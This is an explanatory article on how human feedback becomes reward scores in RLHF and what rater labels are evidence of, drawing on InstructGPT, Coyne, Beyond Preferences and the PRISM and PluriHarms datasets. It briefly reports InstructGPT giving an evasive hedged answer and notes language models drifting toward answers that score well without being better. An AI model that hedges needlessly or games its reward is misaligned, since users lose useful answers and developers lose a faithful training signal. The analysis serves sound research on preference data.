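# Which human feedback should count as evidence of a person's preferences when training reward models

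## How human feedback becomes a reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI models, mainly the language models behind chatbots, to produce outputs that people judge to be good. Developers ask people to judge a model's outputs and use those judgments to build a second model, the reward model, which gives any output a score meant to predict how much people would prefer it. They then train the first model to produce outputs that score well. The method is useful when nobody can write down what makes an output good. For example, no program can check whether a letter of condolence is tactful, but most people who see two such letters can pick the better one.

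The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method to economics, philosophy and optimal control, the branch of engineering that steers machines toward a measurable goal. Economists and philosophers have long disputed whether people's choices show what they want. The engineering only requires a number, and once developers have one, they tend to treat it as what people want. Sometimes they're right, but the data records the same click whether a person preferred the answer, had no opinion, was swayed by the wording, or acted on an impulse they would disown an hour later.

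### From a click to a trained model

A well-documented example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built by further training its earlier language model, GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had written to some 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the request a user types in). The next stage, which concerns preferences, has four steps.

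**Collecting comparisons.** OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through a screening test. These contractors are raters, meaning people recruited to judge outputs, usually under instructions, whereas users judge outputs while using the system for their own purposes. Each rater saw a prompt, usually from an OpenAI customer, and ranked between four and nine answers to it. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, with four answers making 6 pairs and nine making 36. Each pair yields a label, which is the record in the training data of which answer was chosen and which was rejected.

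**Fitting a reward model.** The team took a language model, removed the final layer, which normally produces the next word, and trained the rest to output a single number. Training adjusts the model's parameters until chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones. When the team shuffled all the pairs together and treated each as separate evidence, a single pass through the data made the reward model overfit, meaning that it fitted its training pairs too closely and did worse on new ones. One person ranking nine answers produces thirty-six pairs, so the team kept all the pairs from each ranking together as a single unit.

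**Training against the reward model.** From here on no human needs to look at individual answers. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model toward answers that score higher. If this goes on too long, the language model drifts into answers that score well without being any better. To limit that, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for straying from the model they had started with. Leaving aside some refinements, the algorithm maximises

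reward score − β × log(probability of the answer now ÷ probability of the answer at the start)

where β sets the price of straying. An answer that has become twice as likely as it was at the start costs 0.69β.

**Deploying the model.** The developer releases the model to users, whose reactions can provide new feedback. The developer can then repeat the earlier steps with new answers.

The procedure worked by its own measure, since raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 model 85% of the time. But Ouyang and colleagues write that it aligns the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers. The raters hadn't written most of the prompts, so they had to infer what the customer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the raters could be wrong.

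Human preferences now have a narrower role than they did in 2022. When a program can check an answer, as with a maths problem or code that has to pass a test, developers can reward correctness directly. Lambert says in *Lecture 8*, which accompanies the textbook, that they use preferences when there is no right answer. Human feedback is therefore used for questions where nobody can check it against anything else.

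### The kinds of feedback, and who gives them

A feedback signal is anything a person does that developers use as training information. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) sorts these signals into eleven classes, several of which make sense mainly for robots. Most feedback for chatbots falls into six kinds.

| Feedback signal | What the person does | Who typically gives it |
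|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the better of two answers, or ranks several | Raters; also users who see two answers side by side |
| Rating | Scores one answer, say from 1 to 5 | Raters |
| Thumbs-up or other reaction | Marks one answer as good or bad | Users |
| Edit | Corrects or rewrites the answer | Raters or users |
| Written reason | Explains in words what is good or bad about it | Raters, sometimes users |
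| Continued use | Keeps reading, closes the tab, asks the same thing again | Users, without meaning to give feedback |

Continued use differs from the other kinds of feedback because a person who closes a tab isn't trying to tell the developer anything, while a person who ranks answers is. Kaufmann and colleagues call signals like closing a tab implicit and note that they are far easier to obtain.

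Comparisons are still the most common form of feedback. People find them easier to give than ratings, and more consistent, since one rater's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3. But each comparison carries very little information, and developers usually discard some of it. Anthropic's early interface let raters place their choice on an eight-point scale, from strongly favouring one answer to strongly favouring the other. Lambert describes how the developers reduced this to chosen and rejected before training, so strong and very slight preferences produced the same label. A scale with an even number of points also has no middle, so a rater who sees no difference still has to favour one answer. Other interfaces offer a tie, which developers commonly count as half a vote for each answer, or an "incomparable" button, which removes the pair from the data.

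Outsiders can see very little of how companies now turn human feedback into reward scores. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public sets are NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections. Companies mostly buy their labels from vendors, whose standard contracts often forbid publishing them. In Lambert's sketch of a small deal, worth about $500,000, the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones for poor quality, using criteria that outsiders won't see. Outsiders also don't know what mix of human and AI-generated preferences goes into the latest models. OpenAI published the instructions it gave InstructGPT's raters but later took them down, and Lambert has put a recovered copy back online. Anyone trying to judge what a commercial label is evidence of will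 therefore usually lack both the instructions and any description of the rater.

### What the reward model does with one click

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to have an operation. Answer A says that 90 of 100 patients survive and recommends the operation. Answer B says that 10 of 100 patients die and sets out the alternatives. A rater reads both and picks A.

To turn this into scores, developers nearly always use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It starts from the idea that each item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of one item beating another is its share of their combined strength. If the strengths are p_A and p_B, then A wins with probability p_A ÷ (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score r gives the form in which reward modellers use it:

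P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early paper on the method, compares reward scores to chess ratings. The difference in reward between two outputs estimates the chance that a human picks one over the other, much as the difference in Elo points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other.

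Suppose the reward model currently gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The strengths are then about 3.32 and 1.22, and A's share of the total is 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a rater will pick A 73% of the time. This prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%. A score on its own therefore doesn't tell you whether an answer is good. As Lambert points out, both answers in a pair can be wrong, and one of them still becomes the chosen answer.

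Training needs a measure of how badly the prediction missed. That is the loss, and here it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to what the rater actually did:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the rater chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training changes the parameters slightly to lower the average loss over all the labels. Each label's effect on the score gap is proportional to the probability of the choice the rater didn't make, which is 0.27 if the rater chose A and 0.73 if the rater chose B. The less expected choice, B, therefore has 2.7 times the effect. This is sensible if surprising labels are informative, but unfortunate if the rater clicked B by mistake.

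Now suppose 100 raters judge the same pair and 73 pick A. The average loss is lowest when the gap is very nearly 1.0, so a gap of 1.0 means that about 73 out of 100 raters choose A. The gap depends on how often people choose A, not on how much they care. If two answers differ only by a typo and every rater picks the one without it, the gap will be huge, but it will be zero if the answers differ on something important and the raters split evenly.

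### Three assumptions in the fit

Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF, and the InstructGPT results support this, if working well means producing answers that raters pick. Treating the scores as a record of what people want requires three further assumptions, which fitting the model doesn't test: that the person has a preference, that the task captures it, and that errors cancel when developers pool the labels. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists ten unstated premises of the method, including versions of the first two assumptions and the related premise that one model can represent many people's preferences at once.

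A label records an expressed preference, such as A over B, and is supposed to be evidence of an underlying preference, the attitude the person actually holds. The formula assumes that this underlying preference exists. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) states that developers can derive a reward function from people's choices if they assume that such a function generated those choices. The rater in the operation case may never have thought about how they would like to hear about surgical risk, but they still have to choose a response. If they choose A, its score rises just as much as it would if the choice reflected a settled conviction.

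Even a rater with firm views may be judging answers by written instructions instead of by those views. InstructGPT's raters were told to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but for the final evaluations Ouyang and colleagues asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A rater told to favour helpfulness might well choose answer A, because it answers the question. The same rater, with the same preferences, might choose B if told to favour truthfulness and harmlessness, because B keeps the risk of death in view and pushes nobody toward surgery.

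If each rater misjudges in a random direction, the mistakes average out across thousands of labels, as they do in ordinary measurement. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the required assumption, which is that the scores raters have in mind are centred on the answers' real scores. Random slips pose little threat to this, and as early as 2017 *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* allowed for a 10% chance that the human answers at random. A bias that raters share does not average out. Suppose people are evenly divided between A's advice and B's, but A says "90 survive" where B says "10 die", and A's wording is so much pleasanter to read that 73 in 100 raters pick A. The gap between the two reward scores then settles at 1.0, and ten thousand more raters with the same bias would only make that estimate more precise.

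Disagreement between raters is just as hard to interpret. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Some of their disagreements will come from carelessness and others from wanting different things, but a single score per answer can't distinguish the two. The reward models matched the choices of the raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time, about as often as one rater matched another. That is a respectable result, but it only compares labels with labels, so it could be just as high if the labels didn't reflect what anybody wanted.

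Experiments are needed to determine how far the assumptions fail in practice. A standard theorem lets economists represent a person's preferences with a single number, but only if those preferences meet certain conditions, such as being complete and consistent with one another. Lambert says in the lecture that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF.

The developer has learned only that this rater, on this screen and under these instructions, picked A over B. The rater may have wanted a recommendation and would have accepted one from either answer. The word "survive" may have swayed them, although 90 survivors in 100 and 10 deaths in 100 are the same fact. They may have thought the list of alternatives was too long, or had no view and picked the answer on the left. These explanations call for quite different chatbots, but they all produce the same label. The reward model will divide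 the credit among the survival figure, the recommendation and the missing alternatives based on patterns in the rest of the data. In the third step, the language model learns to give more answers like A to people who really are deciding whether to have the operation.

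## What a label is evidence of

A label is evidence of a rater's preference only to the extent that a different preference would have changed the label. Suppose raters who want answer A pick it 90% of the time, and raters who want answer B pick A by mistake 20% of the time. A click on A is then 4.5 times as likely if the rater wants A, which makes it decent evidence. Now suppose the developer gives everyone a rule that makes A the correct choice and pays them to follow it. Both groups then pick A 90% of the time, the ratio falls to 1, and the developer learns nothing from the click about what anyone wants. The label may still be good, but it is evidence of something else, which depends on the job the developer hired the rater to do.

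### Three jobs for a rater

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three such jobs, which he thinks developers run together.

Raters may be hired to judge answers as the designers would. The designers know roughly what they want the model to write but don't have time to judge every answer. In this case, if a rater and a designer disagree, the designer is right by definition and can overrule the rater.

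Raters may instead supply evidence about something the designers don't already know. This can be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether it finds a joke offensive. To learn a community's opinion, designers can hire people who are good at judging what others think, or they can hire a cross-section of the community and ask each person for their own view.

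Finally, raters may have the authority to decide. Their decision then gives the company a reason to act because of who they are, whether or not there was a correct answer. A single contractor hired through a website lacks this authority. Coyne thinks a group could acquire it if it were a random or representative sample of the public and the company agreed to be bound by its decisions, much like a small legislature. A label of this kind is more like a vote than testimony, since a vote counts regardless of how hard the voter thought about it.

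Only polling a cross-section and letting representatives decide call for the rater's own view. In the other arrangements, a rater who does the job well sets aside their own tastes. The table lists what Coyne thinks each arrangement requires of the rater.

| The rater's job | Whom to hire | A suitable question | How to check the labels | What to do about disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Against the designers' own answers, or against other raters | Treat it as error and take the majority |
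| Give evidence about a fact | People with the relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | Against other raters | Usually take the majority |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A cross-section, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither check is suitable | Keep the proportions |
| Decide as representatives | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither check is suitable | Settle it by what is fair, with majority rule as the usual starting point |

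Taking the majority label makes sense for factual questions as long as raters do better than chance and make their mistakes independently. If each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%. But a minority view about what is offensive isn't a mistake of this kind. If 30% of a community takes offence, a developer who records only "not offensive" loses that information.

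Testing raters against gold labels, which are answers the designers supply themselves, can make the data less representative of a community's preferences. Suppose 100 raters represent a community, and 70 of them prefer an answer with a crude joke while 30 prefer the same answer without it. The designers like the joke, so they make that version the gold answer on a series of test items and drop everyone who repeatedly chooses the other one. The share of raters who oppose the joke falls from 30% to zero, and the chance that two raters agree rises from about 58% to 100%. The data looks cleaner but no longer represents the community. This is fine if the designers only want labels that match their own judgment. Gold labels also seem harmless on factual questions where the designers have looked up the answer, since the test then measures whether raters answer correctly.

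Coyne thinks one rater can sensibly do some of these jobs together. Evidence and authority can go together, as they do in a jury: people obey its verdict partly because juries tend to get things right and partly because the jurors are randomly chosen citizens. Evidence and extension can also go together if the designers only want harm judged correctly, in which case they should hire people who know about harm. But a rater can't serve as both authority and extension, because nobody can be both an independent decision-maker and someone the designers correct for deviating.

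### What OpenAI told its raters

Coyne reads InstructGPT as mainly a case of extension, and the details support this reading. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the labelling instructions and answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They screened candidates by comparing their rankings and judgments of sensitive text with the researchers' own, using 75% agreement as a soft cutoff. But they also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech for. That question is odd if the aim is to copy the researchers, and Coyne counts it as a small case of a procedure conflicting with its own aim.

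Screening raters for agreement with the researchers had no obvious effect on how often they agreed with each other. The screened raters agreed 72.6% of the time, while a second group, whom the team hired from the same vendors without screening, agreed 77.3% of the time, though the two figures are only loosely comparable. To save money, the team had only one contractor label most comparisons, so it couldn't have seen any disagreement on those.

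OpenAI published an excerpt from the instructions for the final evaluations. It defines helpful, truthful and harmless, with examples for each, and ranks helpfulness below the other two. Raters may favour the more helpful answer only if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not in a high-stakes domain such as therapy, loan applications, or medical or legal advice. If two answers are about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, raters should rank lower the one more likely to harm the end user, and mark a tie if they can't tell. In borderline cases, raters should pick the answer they would prefer to get if they were the customer asking for help.

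Nearly all of these rating instructions concern OpenAI's priorities. A rater who thinks people should get blunt legal advice, and would want it themselves, still has to mark it down if it is a little less truthful or safe. The guiding principle does call for the rater's own preference, but only as an imaginary customer. The labels therefore show how OpenAI's rules apply in clear cases and something of what the rater would like in close ones, and the data doesn't record which cases were close.

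Coyne is harsher, arguing that raters whose job is to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" won't know whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the community's, so their labels will mix all three. This seems a little unfair to OpenAI, whose definitions clarify much that those words alone leave open. The criticism applies better to shorter instructions, because people interpret identical questions differently, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out. Anthropic went further in 2022, according to Coyne, by letting raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and not filtering them by agreement. Labels collected that way are better evidence of what the raters think, but they leave unclear what question each rater answered.

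Detailed rules can also teach a model something that no rater wants. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to say accurately, and listed them. Ouyang and colleagues thought the pumpkin would probably explode. They suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. If they're right, the evasive answer came partly from raters following their instructions and the reward model learning the rule.

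### Wanting an answer and judging it good

Suppose a developer hires a vegetarian to compare two recipes for beef stew. She picks the one that browns the meat first because it's the better recipe, though she doesn't want to eat either stew. She may also suspect that most people would prefer the other recipe, which takes half the time. Her answer could therefore depend on whether the developer asks which stew she wants, which is the better beef stew recipe, or which most people would want. Developers would check the first by seeing what she cooks for herself, the second by asking experienced cooks, and the third by running a survey.

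Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that raters in RLHF mostly give "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments, such as how well an answer follows its instructions. Developers then describe these judgments as human preferences and add them up as if they measured how well off people would be. But even a sincere report of what someone would enjoy may not match their overall view of what a model should do. In one of the paper's examples, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers may be fair evidence of what they would enjoy, but they are poor evidence of whether users would think the model should do this after considering the law and the writers.

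Counting votes works even less well for judgments of harm. If most raters don't notice that a phrase demeans a minority, the majority label will be "harmless" even though the phrase is harmful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers might instead choose raters from the people most exposed to the harm, who also tend to know more about it.

### Preferences as evidence of values

*Beyond Preferences* bases its larger argument on the limited information in a preference, which formally orders two options without recording why one came first. People usually explain their choices in terms such as "honest", "funny" or "healthy", which both describe and evaluate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in stages. A person evaluates the options on each value separately, weighs the values for the situation at hand to form a preference, and then acts on it. Sometimes the weighing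 produces no order. For example, someone choosing between likely poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom may find neither option better, but not consider them equal either.

The reasons behind a label matter for training because a reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen. Suppose two raters both prefer answer A, one because it is confident and the other because it is short. They will probably disagree about a long, confident answer. A developer could predict this disagreement from their reasons, but not from their identical labels.

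Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a system should learn from preferences as data, but that its target should be the standards appropriate to its role. For a chatbot, that means the ideal of a good assistant. They think the people affected should negotiate those standards. They add that RLHF already works roughly this way in practice and that developers misdescribe it. The InstructGPT instructions fit that claim well.

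But the argument also requires that people's preferences change over time and differ between contexts, so that "satisfy this person's preferences" leaves open which ones. It isn't enough that preferences come from values. A taste for strong tea has reasons behind it, and a good waiter still brings strong tea. The premise that preferences vary is strongest for an assistant that helps someone in all areas of life for years. It is much weaker for a system that helps with groceries or travel plans, where people readily trade cost against quality. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a learned reward score can be appropriate there.

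Negotiated standards have critics as well. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also objects to matching preferences, but its concern is that coherent and locally legitimate preferences can still make societies work badly. If people with such preferences negotiate the standards, the negotiation may endorse those preferences. The paper proposes a non-negotiable floor that rules out many preferences people have. Someone would have to decide what goes into that floor, and raters' labels could hardly settle the question, since the floor is meant to overrule some of those labels.

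### Why developers still collect comparisons

Developers haven't taken this advice. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still describes them as substituting preferences for values. They have a practical reason to do so. According to Lambert, preference data is so rich that they would struggle to replace it. In his lecture, he shows two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. Most people could choose between them, but far fewer could write a good one as a demonstration, and fewer still could list the values such a poem should serve.

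The mathematics of comparisons is also well understood. Stanford's textbook on learning from human preferences describes them as the simplest and best-understood form of preference data, though written feedback carries more information. Even Ouyang and colleagues doubted that comparisons were the most efficient signal, and suggested having raters edit or criticise answers. Other researchers try to elicit people's values directly instead of their choices.

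The practical point mostly fails as a reply to *Beyond Preferences*, though, because a developer can keep collecting comparisons and treat them as evidence of a standard. The developer has to change the question raters see, who answers it, and which answers count as errors. Some of the extra information is already easy to collect. InstructGPT's raters answered eleven yes-or-no questions about each output, including whether it made things up and whether it gave harmful advice. These answers come closer to reasons than a ranking does, but the team trained the reward model on the rankings.

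Coyne proposes that developers use separate raters, instructions and checks for each quality they care about. Experts would judge factual accuracy, a sample of the community would judge offensiveness, and the company would largely decide tone, since the product is its own. This costs more, and the developer must still decide how much each quality counts when they conflict. Coyne admits that he hasn't solved this, but points out that a single overall score already involves some such weighting, which the rater does mentally and nobody else can inspect.

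### Four people judge the operation

Suppose four people compare the two answers about the operation. The first imagines being the patient and picks A, because it would be a relief to be given a recommendation. The second, a nurse, picks B because she thinks a good answer should set out the alternatives when the chatbot knows nothing about the patient's age or health. The third thinks most patients would like a recommendation and picks A. The fourth follows OpenAI's evaluation instructions and picks B, because in a high-stakes domain like medical advice, A can't win by being more helpful if its recommendation is riskier.

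That makes two labels for each answer. A reward model that fits them exactly will give A and B the same score. Yet these four people may not disagree about anything. The nurse might also want a recommendation if she were the patient and agree that most patients would. They gave different labels because they answered different questions, so hiring more raters who answer the same mixture of questions would only reproduce the tie.

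Each label becomes usable once the questions are separated. A surgeon can check the survival figure, which is the same in both answers. A survey of patients can replace the third person's guess. Reasonable people disagree about whether a chatbot should recommend surgery at all, and on Coyne's criteria that question might go to a representative panel. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would lean toward B, since they hold that a good assistant helps a person make a hard choice and doesn't pretend to know which option is best. But none of the four labels is evidence of how this patient weighs the risk of dying against living with the illness. The chatbot would have to ask the patient to learn that, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat this learning as a separate task from learning how to assist.

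## Ratings with no stable preference behind them

Even when every rater answers the same question about the same two responses, a rater may have no settled view to report. Political surveys can have the same problem. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when the same people were asked the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues barely correlated. Many of them seem to have had no stable opinion to measure but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

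Ghafouri and colleagues, who review this research, argue that the same thing happens in RLHF. They expect raters to have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other, but they worry more about judgments of harm, political neutrality, emotional support and controversial advice. Developers most want to know what people value on these topics, but raters may never have thought about them before seeing the question.

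### Four things that can go wrong

A **non-attitude** is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. When survey researchers add an "I don't know" option, the distribution of answers changes a lot, which suggests that many people had been choosing an answer only because they had to. Similarly, a rater who has no preference between two polite replies to "Hello" still has to choose one if there is no option to skip.

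A **constructed preference** is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people don't have a complete ranking of their options before they are asked. Some of the evidence comes from gambling experiments that he and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971. A person choosing between a likely small win and an unlikely large one may pick the likely win but then put a higher price on the unlikely one. This pattern, called preference reversal, makes it hard to say which gamble the person prefers.

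Constructed preferences, unlike non-attitudes, can still tell a developer something about what a rater prefers. Suppose a rater compares an answer that recommends an operation with one that lists alternatives. She picks the first when she is thinking about how frightening it is to decide alone, and the second when she is thinking about overconfident doctors, because she cares about both. If she picks the recommendation 75% of the time, she has a weak preference for it, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be defensible.

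A **measurement artifact** comes from the rating process itself, as when a rater misreads the scale or doesn't read the answer. In one case from the paper, a chatbot repeated the user's message word for word, and the same rater gave this reply scores of 91 and 50. The 91 is hard to explain by any preference.

Finally, raters may interpret the same word differently. One rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. Each may have a firm preference, but when they disagree, the developer can easily assume they have different values when they are only defining the word differently.

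### How to test for each

The tests all rely on the idea that a settled preference should survive changes that have nothing to do with it.

| Problem | What the developer does | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Repeats the item later, unchanged | The answer changes although the item hasn't |
| Constructed preference | Rewords the item without changing its meaning | The answer changes with the wording |
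| Measurement artifact | Switches the order of the answers, or includes an obviously failed answer | The rater keeps choosing the same position, or scores the failure highly |
| Same word, different meanings | Compares groups of raters and interviews some of them | Groups that usually agree diverge on one kind of answer |

For repeated items, Ghafouri and colleagues define a rater's consistency as

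number of repeated items scored about the same both times ÷ number of repeated items

Two ratings on a 100-point scale can count as "about the same" if they are within 15 points of each other. When a rater chooses between two answers, "about the same" means making the same choice both times, so a rater who flips a coin will match their own earlier choice half the time on average, for a score of 0.5.

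No single test is enough to identify ratings with no stable preference behind them. A rater who always clicks the answer on the left gets a perfect consistency score when the developer repeats items in the same order, and zero when the sides are switched. A rater who always picks the longer answer without reading either passes both tests, and also passes the rewording test if the longer answer stays longer. Repetition also can't distinguish a non-attitude from an unstable constructed preference, because both make the answer change.

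Consistency tests don't detect when a rater and the developer understand the question differently. The nurse in the operation case will choose the answer that sets out the alternatives whether she is asked today, next month or with the two answers' positions switched. But if the developer wanted to know which answer patients would find most comforting, her label is evidence about something else.

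Comparing groups can reveal this kind of problem. Suppose nurses and other raters give similar scores to most answers, but nurses score confident medical recommendations 30 points lower. Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental traits, call this differential item functioning. The nurses may understand "helpful" differently, or they may just know more about surgery. The scores can't distinguish these explanations, so the developer has to ask the nurses. The test will also miss raters whose interpretations don't follow any group the developer thought to compare, which is another reason for interviews.

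A basic check of rater consistency is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 job. Twenty repeats are enough to catch most raters who are guessing, since someone flipping a coin has only a 2% chance of matching on 15 or more. But a rater whose true consistency is 75% could easily score 65% or 85%, so twenty repeats are too few to rank the remaining raters.

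### Similar items in two datasets

Most preference datasets can't support these tests, because the same person almost never rates the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two datasets that come closer to supporting them.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) describes conversations between 1,500 recruited people and 21 language models. Each person wrote an opening message and saw up to four answers from different models. They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they could not see. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two answers at each turn. The researchers gave no guidelines on what made an answer good.

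Kirk and colleagues chose scores over comparisons partly because researchers can convert scores into rankings but not rankings into scores. Preference reversals cast some doubt on that conversion, because the ranking derived from a person's scores may differ from the one they would have given if asked directly.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts, rather than answers, was on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers gave a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and a question about trafficking children as an example of 100. Participants rated everything else according to their own values.

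Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. To measure similarity, they used a model that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, then scored how closely the lists matched, with 1 being an exact match. They set the similarity threshold at 0.9 for PRISM and lowered it to 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

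The PRISM pairs included 44 in which the same person had given different scores to exactly the same answer, from the same model, to the same message. The scores were between 15 and 90 points apart, with an average gap of 35. The researchers sorted these cases by hand:

- They classed 25 as non-attitudes. One person said "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and rated it 10, 50 and 100.
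- They classed 14 as constructed preferences. Someone asked whether Kanye West was a good role model and scored the chatbot's noncommittal reply 87 and 54, perhaps finding it balanced one time and evasive the other.
- They classed 4 as measurement artifacts, including the repeated message above.
- They classed 1 as a real but unsettled attitude. A chatbot agreed with a user's remark about people who lead insurrections, and the user scored it 63 and 85.

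Researchers used PluriHarms to test whether people's ratings change when a prompt is reworded. The 673 pairs of ratings come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged three of those seven to be the same request in different words. In one of the three, both prompts asked how to manipulate boron, which controls the reaction in a nuclear reactor, while defeating the safety systems. One person rated one version 100 and the other 0. Across the three equivalent pairs, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

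### How much of this is instability

The headline figures overstate the problem. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 involved identical answers. In the other 71, the person gave different scores to different answers, as the researchers had asked.

The paper also reports that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their similar pairs. This is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 19.9% unless a few very consistent people supplied most of the pairs. The median is much closer to the 54.9% in a robustness check of 43,933 pairs. PRISM's 8,011 conversations, with up to four answers to each opening message, would produce about 48,000 pairs of answers to the same message, so the robustness check may mostly count cases where someone liked one model's answer more than another's.

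Even some of the 44 exact repeats may have been on the screen at the same time, although Ghafouri and colleagues treat them as ratings from different occasions. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two answers from a single model, and a model can easily produce the same reply twice. One of the published cases is a reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice" that mentions tips on investing. It seems unlikely that someone typed that message in two separate conversations and got the same reply both times. If the replies appeared side by side, the rater may have moved one slider and ignored the other. Four of the nine published PRISM examples include a score of exactly 50, which is where an untouched slider might sit.

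A greeting's score could also depend on the other greetings shown with it. A rater might find "Hi there!" fine next to three similar greetings but dull next to a funny one. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds some noise to each person's scores.

Sorting the 44 cases also required judgment. Coders considered whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, and leaned toward "non-attitude" if they thought not. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar messages in that category. This pattern follows largely from how the cases were sorted, though Ghafouri and colleagues take it as evidence that their categories are meaningful. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores, and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently. Because they examined only cases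 where the scores differed, the 44 cases can't be used to estimate how often people rate the same thing the same way.

The PluriHarms figure has a bigger problem because two similar prompts in the final set may well be versions that were supposed to differ in harm. Li and colleagues built the dataset by having a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two versions of each. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged that four of the seven pairs did differ in harm. In one of these pairs, both prompts ask for a description of children tormenting a cat, but one is much more graphic.

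Their tables allow an estimate of how this affects the 35.7%. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs, the person had given the worse prompt a clearly higher score, which the researchers count as consistent later in the paper. Another 31 were clear reversals. One person, for example, rated the milder cat story 100 and the graphic one 6. About 82 came from the three equivalent pairs, and most of the rest were probably exactly at the 15-point cutoff.

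The equivalent pairs are the best evidence in the paper, and imprecision alone can't explain them. Suppose a rater has a settled view of each prompt, but her slider ratings vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 points. Two ratings of the same thing would then differ by more than 15 points 29% of the time, and by more than 30 points 3% of the time. The actual figures were 29% and 17%, so imprecision could account for the total number of discrepancies, but not for so many large ones.

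The large gaps were concentrated in the two technical pairs. Of the raters, 24% differed by more than 30 points on the pair about reactors, and 22% did on the pair about reverse-engineering software. Only 5% did on a pair of harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. People who don't know what boron does in a reactor may have to judge the danger from the tone of the request.

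Raters may also have noticed a difference that the researcher who compared the prompts thought unimportant. In one reactor prompt, the user asks how to increase reactivity quickly while ignoring alarms, which sounds like sabotage. In the other, the user asks how to get the most power out of the reactor, which sounds more like a reckless engineer. Raters gave the first an average score of 79.6 and the second 64.7. If the wording had only confused people at random, the averages should have been closer. Either the wording swayed many raters in the same direction, or many raters sensibly thought that one request was worse.

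The same dataset contains evidence of stability. Li and colleagues showed a language model 100 of one person's ratings and had it predict that person's other 50. Its average error was about 20 points, compared with 25 when it saw the group's average ratings instead. People's ratings of some prompts therefore help predict their ratings of others, which couldn't happen if all the ratings were non-attitudes. Some of the improvement may come just from learning whether a person tends to give high or low scores.

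Before their conversations, participants in PRISM said how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity, but these statements correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a model. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topics, the models or the design of the task might be responsible.

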